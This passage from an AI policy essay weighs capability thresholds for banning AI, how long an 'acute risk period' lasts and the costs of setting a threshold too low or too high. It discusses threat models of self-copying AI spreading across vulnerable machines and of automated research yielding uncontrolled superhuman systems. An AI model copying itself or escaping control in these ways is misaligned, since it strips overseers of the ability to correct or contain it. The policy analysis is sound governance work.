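The scarce input that defenders could control depends on the threshold. A biological weapon requires laboratory equipment and materials. Automated AI research may require chips for experiments, in which case controlling its physical inputs again means controlling compute. A replicating system needs machines to run on. Hacking requires almost no physical input beyond a computer, so defenders have to make the targeted software more secure. A superhuman system might find routes to harm that nobody has thought to guard against, so a list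 of controlled materials would be weak protection.

### When the acute risk period could end

LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines the acute risk period as the time when nuclear war or AI could destroy all of civilisation. On that definition, it ends once humanity is mature enough, and has spread far enough through space, that no single act could destroy everyone. For AI alone, it is the time when some actor could cause an AI catastrophe, and its start and end depend on the capability threshold.

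| Threshold | Has the period started? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| One working copy | Yes, if copying alone counts | Too few vulnerable machines for copies to spread |
| Automated AI research | Possibly | Safe control of the systems that the research produces |
| Help with weapons | Probably, for some attacks | Defences that work even against well-advised attackers |
| Broadly superhuman AI | No | Reliable control, and a way to stop others from building uncontrolled systems |

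For weapons, the period of exposure can end for one kind of attack at a time. If good enough defences take D years to build and the buffer lasts W years, people are exposed for D − W years. For example, if defences take five years and the buffer lasts one, the exposure is four years. Delaying open releases by a year reduces it to three, and also starting work on defences a year earlier because of a good forecast reduces it to two. A new dangerous ability starts another period of exposure, so the risk ends for good only if defences can keep up with new methods of attack.

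The period that begins with automated AI research could be very short, because that research leads to stronger systems. If those systems are safe and their owners use them well, they might help end the other periods too. Otherwise, the danger becomes that of superhuman AI.

A ban on superhuman AI postpones the acute risk period but doesn't end it. The ban has to last until people can build such systems safely and can also deal with anyone who builds an unsafe one. A low ultimate minimum makes the second condition much harder to meet, because solving the technical problem of control doesn't ensure that every owner of a gaming computer will use the solution.

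### The cost of choosing the wrong threshold

A threshold is too low if it counts harmless systems as dangerous, and too high if it leaves out systems that can cause a catastrophe. A simple comparison of the two errors uses three quantities: B, the benefits that a ban would sacrifice, H, the harm it might prevent, and p, the chance of that harm without the ban. The ban is worthwhile if

p × H > B

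Suppose B is $500 billion. If H is $100 trillion, the ban is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5%. If H is only $1 billion, the damage figure in the California and New York laws, even certain harm wouldn't justify the ban. A threshold that is sensible for triggering a safety report can therefore be far too low for a ban.

This comparison leaves out the possibility of changing the policy later. A government can relax a ban that proves too broad, but it can't verify that everyone has deleted a dangerous model it permitted. Barnett adds that restraint may become impossible without clear warning, and therefore recommends acting early.

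However, a threshold that is too low does more damage than a year of lost benefits. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warns that over-regulation could give some people or values too much power at the expense of others. Controls on home computers would need a surveillance system, and the people who run it might keep it when the rules change. A low threshold can also encourage fatalism. Governments that treat one self-copying model as the point of no return may conclude that restraint has failed and stop trying to prevent superhuman AI while prevention is still possible.

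Setting the threshold too high is most dangerous if one capability leads cheaply to another, as in the earlier example of an automated researcher that builds a superhuman system. By the time anyone recognised the superhuman system, the government would already have lost much of its control over research and training. Even someone who cares only about superhuman AI therefore has a strong reason to set the limit for a ban below full research automation.

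That choice also has a drawback. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers it less clear how much this would speed up AI or create severe risks. It recommends preparing now without assuming that a slowdown will be necessary, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

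Some preparations are useful under several thresholds. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use and requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities. Renting chips to small customers through the cloud instead of selling them would limit the spread of hardware. Customers would lose some privacy and independence, but governments could adopt a stricter threshold later much more easily than if the chips were already in thousands of private buildings.
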